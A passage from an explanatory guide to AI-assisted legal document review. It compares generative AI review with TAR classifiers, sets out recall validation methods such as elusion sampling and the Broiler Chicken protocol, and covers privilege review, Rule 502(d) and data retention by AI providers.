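Redgrave LLP calculates that aiR cut human time by 98%, but that figure excludes the time people would spend reading the documents aiR marked. aiR marked about 22% of the sample, and seven in ten of those documents were not responsive. That rate of marking implies some 10,000 marked documents in the full collection. The firm says that aiR's broader selection would send more documents to people for possible review. At the contract reviewers' pace of about 31 documents an hour, reading 10,000 would take roughly 330 hours. Including that time would reduce the saving to about 70%,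 which is still large.

The study is only partly independent. One Redgrave lawyer wrote the instructions and another decided what the right answers were. Relativity, which makes both tools, offers the study for download in *Putting Gen AI to the Test* and calls it independent. However, the authors counted close calls against aiR, as Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, points out in *Gen AI TAR*. He considers the study serious work, but concludes that it shows a language model beating one particular TAR set-up at yes-or-no sorting, and that its headline, "Better Than TAR", goes too far.

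### What happens when both tools do the same task

Redgrave shared its data with Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis in October 2026 with, according to Robinson, a third author, Jeremy Pickens of the legal services company Elevate. They argue that the study's two recall figures measure different tasks. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if a contract reviewer had marked it responsive, while with aiR the model's label was final. They call the first task filtered and the second unfiltered.

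Suppose both tools had correctly picked out the pump engineer's email, but a contract reviewer had then marked it not responsive. The managed review would lose the email and aiR would keep it. Cormack and Grossman scored each tool on both tasks to remove this difference.

| | aiR recall | Relativity Active Learning recall |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered: a contract reviewer must also mark the document responsive | 59.5% | 64% |
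| Unfiltered: everything the tool selects counts | 88% | 97.2% |

In the filtered task, no tool could score above 64%, because the contract reviewers had rejected the rest of the documents that Reiss accepted.

The unfiltered result makes the classifier look better than it is. Its cut-off included 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, so it was likely to capture most of the relevant ones. If the company had handed them all over, about nine in ten would have been irrelevant. aiR found 88% of the relevant documents by selecting only about 10,000. Cormack and Grossman accept that using Relativity Active Learning this way would probably be disproportionate.

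The reanalysis's better evidence comes from comparing the tools at the same number of documents. It plots how recall rises as a lawyer goes further down each classifier's ranking, and finds that aiR's results lie within sampling error of those curves. It also concedes that aiR can outperform Relativity Active Learning at some points on the curve. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so the sampling error is wide and could hide a real difference of several percentage points. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that aiR is much better than a classifier, but it doesn't establish that they are equal.

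S-CAL, the version of continuous active learning in which people label only a sample, did well with far less labelling. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions, leaving out the 1,000 documents that Reiss had judged. Over 20 trials, its average performance substantially matched aiR's, whether or not borderline documents counted as responsive. It could also exceed 90% recall, which aiR never reached, though any ranking reaches 100% if lawyers read far enough down it.

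At the contract team's pace, 2,000 labels would take about 65 hours, compared with Mangum's 18 hours, but contract reviewers usually charge much less per hour than a specialist at a law firm.

Cormack and Grossman designed S-CAL and ran it after the other results were known, so a new, independent test would carry more weight. They list other limits. The data come from one matter, one team of reviewers and one attempt at writing instructions. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million. Redgrave has kept its instructions and how it developed them confidential, so nobody outside can repeat the aiR review. The opioid litigation is also famous, so a language model may have learned a good deal about it from news reports in its training data, an advantage it would not have in a case about an obscure pump.

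A search found no published reply from the Redgrave team by early December 2026. Robinson reports that they have left analyzing the manual review of the full collection for later work. Their paper had already described the 64% as "not a property of the algorithm in isolation", so the two sides agree about what the number measures but disagree about whether it can support a claim that generative AI outperforms TAR.

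It does support the narrower claim that a company choosing between those two services, one of which left the final decisions to contract reviewers, would have found more of the responsive documents with aiR. Much of that advantage came from not letting contract reviewers overrule the tool, which the company could also do with a classifier.

### Why disagreement limits every score

Reiss's opinion determined every score in both papers, and other competent lawyers would have marked different documents. The contract reviewers rejected about a third of the documents he accepted, and he rejected 61% of the ones they accepted. He also changed ten of his decisions after reading aiR's reasons.

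Researchers measure this kind of disagreement by overlap, the number of documents that both people mark responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marks. In the sample, Reiss marked 73 documents and the contract reviewers marked about 120, with 47 in common. The overlap was therefore 47 out of 146 different documents, or 0.32.

The overlap between two reviewers' selections shows how high a score can reasonably go. If two people each mark *n* documents as relevant and agree on *s* of them, the overlap is *s*/(2*n* − *s*). Each person's recall and precision, measured against the other, are both *s*/*n*, which equals twice the overlap divided by one plus the overlap. The overlaps below come from Cormack and Grossman, and the last column applies this formula.

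| Who judged the same documents | Overlap | Recall and precision if both marked the same number |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers and either new team, in the 2010 study | 0.16 | 28% |
| Retired analysts, in two comparisons | 0.30 and 0.35 | 46% and 52% |
| Reiss and the contract reviewers | 0.32 | 49% |
| One archivist on two occasions, identifying public records | 0.60 | 75% |
| The same archivist on two occasions, identifying records under a legal hold | 0.81 | 89% |

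Even the archivist would have scored only 75 to 89% against earlier decisions when applying the same test to the same documents. A tool can raise its recall above that range by marking more documents, as aiR did, but this lowers its precision.

A buyer who sees very high scores should ask who decided the correct answers used to calculate them. Syllo, which sells an AI review system, estimated that its system averaged 97.8% recall and 79.7% precision across ten reviews. Scores like these can occur when the person who checks the sample also wrote the tool's instructions, or sees the tool's answer before deciding.

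Disagreement can also change which method appears best. At its stricter setting, which leaves out borderline documents, aiR had an overlap of 0.42 with Reiss, higher than S-CAL (0.36) or the contract reviewers (0.32). With borderline documents included, as they were for the headline recall of 88%, aiR's overlap fell to 0.28, the lowest of the four. The strict result is the best evidence for aiR in the dispute, but part of the overlap may arise because Mangum and Reiss work at the same firm and could easily have read the legal test in the same way, while the contract reviewers came from outside. Cormack and Grossman raise this possibility, and one expert's labels cannot rule it out. Having several experts from different firms label the same sample would help to test it.

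S-CAL's decisions matched Reiss's more closely than the contract reviewers' did, even though those reviewers had trained it. One plausible reason is that a classifier learns the general pattern in reviewers' decisions without reproducing some of their individual mistakes.

### What the methods cost

Price information is poor. The most recent figures come from the Summer 2026 survey by ComplexDiscovery and EDRM, which drew 47 responses, nearly half of them from law firms. Robinson (2026), in *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document*, reports that 23 respondents gave prices for both language-model review and on-site review by lawyers. Of these, 18 put the language model in a clearly lower price band and none put it in a higher one. The other five gave price bands that were too close to rank or met at 50 cents a document.

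The respondents chose from preset ranges, and nobody checked their answers against invoices. Robinson, who runs the survey, is also chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which sells these services, and some respondents have ties to the company. The survey is reasonable evidence that language models usually cost less per document than lawyers do, but it is too small for a buyer to judge a fair price from it.

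In *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey widens the gap* (Robinson, 2026), 23 of the 47 respondents put on-site human review above $40 an hour, and 24 put remote human review between $25 and $40. At $35 an hour and the pace of the reviewers in the Redgrave study, human review costs a little over a dollar per document. Earlier in 2026, ComplexDiscovery put language-model review at 11 to 50 cents per document.

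Those prices leave out the people who run the review. In Robinson's *A complete analysis of the Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), 20 of the 47 respondents put project management above $200 an hour. Some vendors also include AI review in a wider subscription, which makes the price of reviewing a single document hard to work out. The director of litigation technology at the law firm Finnegan said that Relativity began including unlimited AI-assisted review in October 2025. But Cormack and Grossman found that Relativity's documentation described an allowance of AI "units" with charges beyond it. Relativity declined to tell them how large the allowance and the charges were, so a buyer should get both figures in writing.

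A more expensive language model may not be more accurate. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes a June 2026 test of nine models by the vendor DecoverAI. The most expensive model came next to last. The cheapest cost 68 times less and finished only 0.075 behind the leader on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. The exact order of the models means little, because only 27 of the 100 documents were responsive and a single document therefore changes recall by almost four percentage points.

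### How richness and size change the choice

Vendors often compare the cost of using their tools with the cost of having people read every document, which almost any tool can beat. eDiscovery Today's *More Accurate (Gen)AI Doesn’t Always Reduce Total Document Review Costs* (2026) summarises Pickens's objection to one such comparison, in which a law firm reported saving 50% with generative AI. Only about 3% of the firm's documents were responsive. Pickens estimates that an older classifier might have reached 90% recall at 10% precision. People would then have read 27% of the collection, and the saving after other costs would have been almost 70%.

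Pickens puts the going price of a traditional classifier at zero per document and assumes 10 cents for a language model. The savings in reading from a more precise language model therefore have to cover its fee. In the pump case, suppose that both tools find 90% of the responsive documents and that people read every marked document at $1 each. Suppose also that half of the documents the classifier marks are responsive, compared with three-quarters for the language model. Running the language model on 200,000 documents costs $20,000.

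| Richness | Documents to read with the classifier | Documents to read with the language model | Reading cost saved by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,200 | 4,800 | $2,400 |
| 5% | 18,000 | 12,000 | $6,000 |
| 20% | 72,000 | 48,000 | $24,000 |

The language model saves more than it costs only at the highest richness, and the break-even point is about 17%. In practice, precision would probably rise with richness for both tools, which would move that point. If the fee fell to one cent, the language model would be worth buying even at 2% richness. The example also assumes that the language model is more precise, an advantage Cormack and Grossman did not find when comparing with S-CAL. Without that advantage, the language model would not reduce the amount of reading, and the lawyers would be paying for speed and written reasons.

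The size of the collection matters because some costs are fixed. Doubling the collection would double both the fee and the savings without changing the break-even point. With 2,000 documents, labelling the 2,000 needed to train S-CAL would mean reading the whole collection. Contract reviewers could read it in about 65 hours, and a lawyer might write good instructions for a language model in 18 hours or less. With 500 documents, people could finish in about 16 hours, so there is little reason to use either tool. With five million, the cost of labelling 2,000 documents for the classifier would be trivial, but a language model at 10 cents a document would cost $500,000.

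A language model is the better choice when time is short, especially if the company can't assemble a team. One lawyer can start writing instructions on the first day, whereas the managed review in the Redgrave study needed 24 people for nine working days. A language model also suits a collection with few known examples of relevant documents, because it can work from a description of what the lawyers want. A classifier is better when the lawyers expect to argue about the cut-off, because they can see roughly what each extra thousand documents would add. With either tool, people must still read the files it can't process.

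The lawyers could also combine methods, an option discussed by speakers on an August 2026 panel about the Redgrave study, according to Elevate (2026). In the earlier S-CAL example, the top 30,000 of the pump maker's documents contained 97.5% of the responsive ones. Running the language model on only those 30,000 would cost $3,000 instead of $20,000. But both steps can miss responsive documents. If the language model found 90% of the responsive documents it received, recall for the whole collection would be about 88% (97.5% × 90%).

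## Measuring what the review missed

The pump maker's lawyers have to measure recall in their own review, because they can't use a recall figure from opioid litigation to estimate how many documents about softening seals they have missed.

Lawyers can't work out how many relevant documents a review missed from the documents it found. The searchers in Blair and Maron's 1985 study thought they were missing one relevant document for every three they had found, when they were missing four for every one. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that labels on the selected documents alone can never put a useful limit on the number missed. Their proof compares two collections with identical selected documents. In one, none of the set-aside documents is responsive, and in the other all of them are. A lawyer who reads only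 the selected documents can't tell the two collections apart.

### Drawing the sample and judging it blind

To validate a review, the lawyers therefore have to read some of what it set aside. The procedure is:

1. Finish the review, including any changes to the cut-off or the instructions, and settle in advance how to draw and judge the sample.
2. Draw documents at random from the whole collection, or draw separate random samples from each part of it.
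3. Give them in mixed order to a lawyer who knows the case, without showing what the tool or the earlier reviewers decided.
4. Count the responsive documents that the review found and the ones it missed, and estimate recall with a confidence interval.
5. Read the missed documents and decide whether to go on searching.

Blind judging matters because lawyers who know that a pile is supposed to be irrelevant, and that the review ends if it is, have a reason to call it irrelevant. A tool's written explanations can also sway them, as aiR's swayed Reiss, the expert in the Redgrave study, on ten documents. Cameron calculates that, on the revised labels, Reiss's blind reading had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. But Reiss took a second look only at documents that he had rejected and aiR had marked responsive, not at those he had accepted, so the revision could only raise aiR's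 recall.

### How large the sample must be

Lawyers often draw about 2,400 documents and describe the result as having "95% confidence, plus or minus 2 points". The number comes from a standard formula. If a share *p* of the documents is responsive, estimates of that share from random samples of *n* documents have a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. For a margin of error *e*, the sample must therefore contain

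*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The lawyers don't know *p* yet, so they use 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. With a margin of error of 0.02, *n* is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or 2,401.

The size of the collection hardly affects the sample size needed. A correction for finite collections reduces the sample to 2,395 for a million documents and 2,373 for the pump maker's 200,000. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) gives 2,395 as a typical sample but attaches a margin of 2.5 points, which would need only about 1,537 documents.

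The 2-point margin applies to the share of sampled documents that are responsive, not to recall, which is the share of responsive documents the review found. At 2% richness, a sample of 2,401 contains about 48 responsive documents, and recall is estimated from those 48 alone. If the review found 38 of them, estimated recall is 79%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%.

To estimate a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points, the lawyers would need about 246 responsive documents in the sample, so they would have to label about 12,000 documents. For a 2-point margin, they would need to label about 55,000, more than a quarter of the collection, even after the finite-collection correction. The Redgrave study's recall intervals were 16 and 23 points wide because they were based on only 73 responsive documents.

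### The elusion trap

A cheaper check is to sample only the set-aside documents and report elusion, the share of them that is responsive. Suppose two companies each review 100,000 documents and agree that a review passes if elusion is no more than 3%.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Documents set aside | 90,000 | 96,000 |
| Elusion | 3% | 3% |
| Responsive documents missed | 2,700 | 2,880 |
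| Responsive documents found | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 72% | 26% |

Both reviews pass. The second company's collection contains 3,880 responsive documents, a richness of 3.9%. If the company had chosen the 96,000 documents to set aside at random, elusion would have been about 3.9%. In its actual review, elusion was less than one percentage point lower. To reach 75% recall while setting aside that many documents, it would have needed elusion of about 1%.

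Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents the review missed by multiplying elusion (the share of set-aside documents that are relevant) by the number of set-aside documents. They then estimate recall by dividing the number of relevant documents found by the number found plus the number missed. A fixed elusion threshold makes sense only if somebody has compared it with richness, the share of the whole collection that is relevant.

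Keeling's *Results Are In* gives a real example from the Redgrave study, in which the managed review had elusion of 3%. In the sample of 1,000, the contract reviewers had left 26 of Reiss's 73 responsive documents among the roughly 880 they discarded. Someone told only that 97% of the discarded documents were irrelevant would have little reason to suspect that the review had missed more than a third of the responsive ones.

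### Losses from successive filters

Most reviews filter the documents more than once, and each filter can lose some of the responsive ones. Suppose the pump maker's search terms keep 80% of its 4,000 responsive documents, or 3,200. A language model then keeps 88% of those, or about 2,800. Recall after both steps is 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%. If people then recheck the model's selections and wrongly reject 15% of the responsive ones, recall falls to about 60%.

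Lawyers who sample only the documents that reached the model would report 88% recall. Douglas Forrest gives a worse case in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists. If search terms with 50% recall, which he considers generous, are followed by technology-assisted review (TAR) with 70% recall, the two steps together find 35% of the relevant documents. Forrest advises plaintiffs, who gain from stricter validation, but the calculation is the same for either side.

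The calculation is exact only if the second figure applies to the documents that passed the first filter. A vendor's 88% from another case may not apply to them. Relevant documents that contain the search terms may also be easier for the model to recognise than those that don't. If so, the model would keep more than 88% of the relevant documents it received, and a test on the filtered documents would overstate how well it would perform on the whole collection.

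In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recommend validating a review that combines several methods with a single sample drawn from the full collection. Three of the five authors work for the vendor Relativity, so this advice comes from within the industry as well as from its critics. To follow it, the company has to keep the documents its search terms excluded and read some of them.

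### How a quality check reported 100% recall

The managed review in the Redgrave study passed its own quality check with a perfect score. The check sampled only documents below the classifier's cut-off, and none of those sampled was responsive. The estimated number of missed documents was therefore zero, so the review was estimated to have found 100% of the responsive documents.

Almost all of the 26 missed documents were above the classifier's cut-off. The percentages in Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis imply that the classifier sent the reviewers 71 of the 73 documents that Reiss accepted. The reviewers read those 71 and rejected 24. The check sampled only documents below the cut-off, where the other two missed documents were, so it could not have caught the 24 that the reviewers rejected.

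A wrong label can do further damage because the classifier also learns from it. If a reviewer rejected the pump engineer's email, the software might lower the scores of similar emails. The Redgrave working paper, which ACEDS quotes at length, gives the same explanation.

Elusion-based recall thus assumes that, among the documents people read, every accepted one is responsive and every rejected one is not. Errors of either kind inflate the estimate. Cameron points out that the team used a long-established method correctly, and that validation has to cover the people and the software together.

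### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, from the United States District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, set out a way to measure what a review missed. Maura Grossman wrote it as special master, a person the court appoints to manage part of a case. The order requires a party to validate its review once it believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents. If the party used TAR, it draws random samples of 500 documents that the review found responsive, 500 that a person rejected, and 2,000 that TAR excluded from human review. If people read everything, it samples 500 documents they found responsive and 2,500 they rejected.

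The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where they came from. A lawyer who knows the case then judges them all. The judging is blind, but it may not be independent, because this lawyer may have worked on the original review.

For the pump maker, the results might be:

| Category | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
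| Accepted by reviewers | 3,600 | 500 | 450 | 3,240 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 6,400 | 500 | 30 | 384 |
| Never read | 190,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 380 |

Estimated recall is 3,240 divided by the total of 4,004, or 81%. An elusion sample alone would have given 3,600 / (3,600 + 380), or 90%, because it does not account for documents the reviewers wrongly marked as relevant or not relevant.

The 81% recall estimate is still uncertain. Each responsive document in the unread sample represents 95 in the collection, and finding four in 2,000 is consistent with about 100 to 970 unread responsive documents. That range would put recall between 70% and 87%, before allowing for error in the other two samples.

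The company must give the other side and the special master the recall estimate, a table showing the source and coding of every sampled document, and copies of the non-privileged responsive documents it had missed. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete, and the special master decides if they can't agree. If many responsive documents remain, not counting marginal ones and duplicates, the review continues and the company repeats the validation as needed. Judges in later cases over Uber and insulin prices have ordered validation that follows the same pattern.

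The protocol defines the collection as the documents left after search terms and other culling, and it assumes that somebody has already established that this collection is adequate. If the pump maker's search terms had excluded a fifth of the responsive documents, the 81% would not reflect that loss.

The judging lawyer's mistakes can also distort the result, sometimes against the company. If the lawyer wrongly marks one in 200 of the unread documents as responsive, scaling up to 190,000 documents falsely adds 950 to the estimated number missed and lowers estimated recall from 81% to 65%. A second lawyer should therefore recheck the few documents that determine the estimate, without knowing which category they came from.

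### A comparison of the two checks

O'Halloran and colleagues compared elusion samples with blind samples of every category in Irish litigation over the failure of a large insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten broad categories of material, using both CAL and a leading commercial tool. The case settled before the team could finish, but it completed blind checks for six categories. The estimates of the commercial tool's recall were:

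| Request | Elusion sample, judged by the original reviewers | Same sample, judged by an independent reviewer | Blind sample of every category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

If the blind samples were right, the original reviewers' elusion estimates were 16 to 36 points too high for five requests and 14 points too low for the sixth. Using an independent reviewer did not fix the estimates. On request 7 the estimate moved further from the blind result, and on request 9 it fell by 51 points because a few documents can change the estimate a lot when the sample is small. An independent reviewer who judges only the unread documents also can't detect the original reviewers' mistakes in the documents they had read.

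The study calls for lawyers to abandon elusion tests. Grossman and Cormack, who co-wrote it, have a stake in CAL, and the blind results depend on one person's judgment. But the study took place in live litigation with paid barristers, and the gaps are large enough that an elusion sample is hard to defend as the only evidence of recall. Such a sample is still useful as part of a wider one.

### What a sample can guarantee

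The lawyers cannot justifiably promise 81% just because the estimate is 81%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate what the lawyers could promise, using exact probabilities instead of the usual approximations.

The simplest case is a random sample of *n* documents that contains no responsive ones. By the "rule of three", the lawyers can then be 95% confident that responsive documents make up no more than about 3/*n* of the pile. For a sample of 2,000 of the pump maker's unread documents, that limit is 0.15%, so as many as 285 responsive documents could remain in the pile.

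Stronger guarantees require labeling many more documents. To certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 responsive documents remain among the 190,000, the lawyers would have to label about 5,600 and find none responsive. To certify that fewer than ten remain, they would have to label about 49,000 and again find none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, if the guarantee must hold whatever the documents contain, no other way of choosing which documents to label can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

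To certify recall, lawyers can compare a cautious low estimate of the responsive documents found with a cautious high estimate of those missed. The method is defined for two groups, selected and excluded documents, but it extends to the three in the pump case. There, the low estimate is about 3,130 responsive documents among those accepted, and the high estimates are about 540 among those rejected and 970 among those unread. If each estimate is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the lawyers could say with 92.5% confidence that recall is at least 67%.

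The guarantee is valid only if the lawyers finalize the review before they see the labels. Suppose all four missed documents in the unread sample are German test reports. The lawyers add a sentence about such reports to the language model's instructions, run it again, and it now finds all four. The change is sensible, but the lawyers can no longer use those documents to test the review, because they wrote the sentence to catch them. They need a fresh sample, and they cannot keep drawing new ones until the review passes. If a review that falls short of the target has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

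The guarantee also assumes that every label in the sample is correct, which no lawyer can promise. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that recall estimates are valid only when they rest on independent judgments, and useful only for comparing one method with another. They propose two ways of building blind judgments into a TAR review, so that lawyers can compare its recall with that of a full manual review. If the pump maker could show that its review had 81% recall and a full manual review would have had 78%, both measured against the same lawyer's labels, that would be better evidence of a reasonable search than the 81% alone.

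### When to stop reviewing

Lawyers validate a review when they think it is finished, so with CAL they first need a rule for when to stop reading. Most rules are based on a fall in the share of relevant documents among those being read. The Irish barristers stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in each of three consecutive batches of 200. Grossman and Cormack's "knee" method uses a graph of responsive documents found against documents read. The line climbs steeply and then bends, and reviewers stop when it is much flatter after the bend than before.

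Reviews that stop under the same rule can have very different recall. Among the Irish reviews that reached the 5% stopping point and had a blind check, CAL's recall ranged from 56% to 93% and the commercial tool's from 24% to 65%. Part of the difference may come from how the commercial tool filled its batches, with 70% top-ranked documents, 20% with middling scores and 10% chosen at random. If 7% of the top-ranked documents in a batch were relevant and none of the others were, just under 5% of the whole batch would be relevant, so it would count towards stopping. O'Halloran and colleagues understand that the provider has since let users remove the extra documents.

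A stopping rule can use random sampling instead. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite one by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, which ends the search only when a statistical test indicates, at a stated level of confidence, that the search has reached its recall target. Reviewers have to read more irrelevant documents under this rule.

In generative AI review, the model labels the whole collection in one run, so reviewers can't use a falling yield of relevant documents to decide when to stop. They base that decision on the validation sample instead.

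### How much recall is enough

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote that estimated recall of roughly 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review when an expert judges the sample blind. It added that the number and content of the missed documents also matter, and may make a somewhat lower figure acceptable or a higher one unacceptable. O'Halloran and colleagues warn against providers who report nearly 100% and treat 75% or more as reasonably high, but neither their figure nor the court's range is a legal minimum.

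Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry but sets no percentage for recall. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, federal courts have ruled too rarely and too narrowly on what counts as successful electronic discovery to give lawyers a benchmark for their work. They advise lawyers to define completion before the review starts, but not as a fixed recall target. Private standards had not provided a benchmark either by January 2021, when *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* reported that no recognised body certified review tools or methods for validating them.

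A single required recall figure would be hard to apply fairly, because a review's estimated recall depends on which lawyer judges the sample. A company could also reach the figure without finding any more relevant documents, by marking borderline documents in the sample as irrelevant. In the pump case, marking two of the four unread documents as irrelevant would raise estimated recall from 81% to 85%.

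Recall also counts every document equally. The four documents in the unread sample might be copies of a newsletter that the factory owner already has, or one of them might be the engineer's warning about the seals. Finding the warning would justify more searching even if recall were 90%, starting with the engineer's other messages and anyone who replied to them.

The decision to review more documents also depends on the cost. In the earlier S-CAL example, the lawyers could find about 300 more responsive documents by reading another 21,000. At a dollar a document, each extra responsive document would cost about $70. Whether that is proportionate depends on the stakes of the case.

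## Protecting privileged and confidential material

Once the pump maker's lawyers know which documents are responsive, they must remove the privileged ones before giving the rest to the factory owner. Mistakes at this stage mostly hurt the pump maker, because if the review misses a privileged document, the factory owner receives the pump maker's legal advice.

### Why privilege is harder to judge than responsiveness

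In US federal courts, attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that were made to get or give legal advice and kept confidential. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepared because they expected litigation. A reviewer therefore has to know who the people on an email were, who else received it and why it was written, but the text often shows none of this.

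Whether an email is privileged can depend on who receives it, even when the words are the same. Suppose the engineer writes, "The seals soften above 80 degrees. What do we have to tell customers?" The message is probably privileged if it goes to the company's lawyer, but not if it goes to the sales manager. If the engineer sends it to the lawyer and copies the outside firm that makes the seals, the copy probably destroys the privilege. A routine test report does not become privileged just because a lawyer is copied on it.

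Whether a party can withhold a document sometimes depends on facts that the document doesn't contain. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (Patti, 2026), a Michigan employment case, a federal magistrate judge had to decide whether the employer could withhold two investigation reports, one written by its compliance counsel and the other by a compliance investigator. The judge read both reports in private, along with declarations the company had filed to explain them, and concluded that the company had prepared the reports in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business. An AI tool given only the reports would not have had the explanations in the declarations.

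Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. The plaintiff in *Warner* had the names of everyone the company's lawyers had interviewed and could have questioned them under oath. In the same way, the factory owner can ask the engineer what happens to the seals at 80 degrees, even if the email to the lawyer stays secret.

### How the tools review for privilege

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), by a lawyer at that US firm, describes using Relativity's aiR for Privilege in an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. The lawyers did not write an instruction for the tool, but they first had to decide whether each law firm, lawyer and outside party named in the documents was on the client's side or against it. Those decisions determined whether a person's presence on a message would create privilege, break it or make no difference. The work took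 one lawyer almost two weeks, partly because some people's roles became clear only from reading particular documents.

The model then used this information to predict whether each document was privileged, assign it a category and give reasons. Some categories were for doubtful cases, such as messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice, or documents full of legal jargon with no apparent lawyer. People sampled the documents labelled privileged and those labelled not privileged, and read more of the doubtful ones. The lawyer found the categories very useful for deciding what to check but made little use of the written reasons.

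Classifying the people first means that one mistake about a person can affect the whole collection. If someone lists the seal supplier's lawyer as the pump maker's own, the tool may wrongly withhold every message that lawyer received. Such an error spreads further than the scattered mistakes of a tired human reader, but it is easier to fix, because changing one entry and rerunning the tool may correct hundreds of predictions.

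Arnold & Porter estimates that aiR for Privilege saved about 75% of the cost of having contract lawyers read everything. It warns that the saving could disappear in a very large collection, because Relativity charges for each document, or in a very small one, because of the time spent preparing. The firm also notes that older TAR tools have been worse at identifying privileged documents than responsive ones, and that aiR for Privilege favours recall over precision. It gives no figures for recall or precision, so its account is useful evidence about labour but provides little evidence of how many privileged documents the tool would miss.

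Even a tool with high recall can miss privileged documents. Suppose 200 of the 3,600 documents the pump maker is about to produce are privileged. The tool flags 500 documents, including 190 of the privileged ones, for a recall of 95%. People read the 500 and release the 310 that aren't privileged. The other ten privileged documents are among the 3,100 that the tool cleared. If the lawyers check a random 500 of those, they have about a one-in-six chance of finding none of the ten. Searching the cleared documents for the name of every lawyer who worked on the matter would be a sensible extra check, and it takes very little effort.

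Withholding too many documents is also a problem, because it deprives the other side of evidence it should have had. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a California federal judge ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents in litigation over social media addiction. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", shorthand for attorney-client privilege. If employees put that label on ordinary messages, a tool that relies heavily on it will withhold those messages too.

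### Machine-drafted privilege logs

When lawyers withhold protected documents, they usually list them in a privilege log. This table gives each document's date, author, recipients and type of protection, along with a short description that does not reveal the protected content. Software can fill in most columns from the metadata. Writing the descriptions takes people much longer, but a language model can draft them from the documents' text.

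A fluent description can still reveal too much. "Email asking counsel whether the company must warn customers that Model 40 seals soften above 80 degrees" reveals the question the client put to the lawyer. "Email requesting legal advice about customer communications" is safer, but if 900 entries use that wording, the factory owner can't assess any of them. The model may also misstate a document's purpose. For example, if Dana Reyes is the company's lawyer, the model could write "requesting legal advice" beside an email asking Reyes to approve a travel budget.

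Whoever checks a draft entry therefore has to open the document, at least for a sample of entries and for every doubtful category. If the other side objects, a judge may have to read the documents, as happened in *Warner*, where the plaintiff had asked for a more detailed log. That is feasible for two reports but hardly for 900 emails. Since December 2025, federal rules have required the two sides to discuss early in the case when and how they will log withheld documents. They could use that discussion to agree that some categories, such as emails with trial counsel after the lawsuit began, need only one entry each, which would leave fewer descriptions to draft and check.

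### Getting a document back under Rule 502(d)

By default, under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a party that hands over a privileged document in a federal case keeps the privilege only if the disclosure was inadvertent, the party had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and it promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. If the pump maker's ten documents reached the factory owner, the two sides could spend months arguing about whether it was reasonable to rely on the tool. The pump maker could cite the official note to the rule, under which screening with advanced analytical software may count as a reasonable step, depending on the circumstances.

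Under Rule 502(d), a judge can rule out that argument in advance by ordering that disclosure in the case does not waive privilege. The order can apply regardless of how much care the disclosing party took, and it binds other federal and state courts. Without an order, an agreement between the two companies would bind only them. Another customer who sued over the same seals could then argue that the pump maker had waived privilege by showing the documents to the factory owner.

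When the pump maker notices the mistake, it tells the factory owner's lawyers. They must promptly return, set aside or destroy the document, stop using it, and take reasonable steps to retrieve any copies they have passed on. They may still ask the judge to rule that the document was never privileged.

If the order protects only "inadvertent" disclosure, the parties may again have to argue about how the mistake happened. No order can make the factory owner's lawyers forget a memo they have read, so an order doesn't replace the privilege review. Retrieving copies has also become harder, because the factory owner's lawyers may have loaded the whole production into an AI service by the time the pump maker asks for its memo back.

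### What an AI service does with a document

The large models behind chatbots and review tools normally run on the provider's computers, so a user who asks about a document sends its text there. Answering the question does not change the model, but the provider may keep a copy of the text and may later use it for training, which adjusts the numbers that make up the model.

Training is the hardest step to undo. A provider can delete a stored file, but it can't pick out the small changes that file made to the model. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, particularly those that appeared many times. One memo from a pump maker would probably leave little that anyone could extract, but the pump maker would have no practical way to confirm this.

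A provider that never trains on its customers' documents may still keep them for weeks in logs and backups, and deleting a conversation from the screen does not necessarily delete those copies. A court can also override a provider's deletion schedule. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright lawsuits against it.

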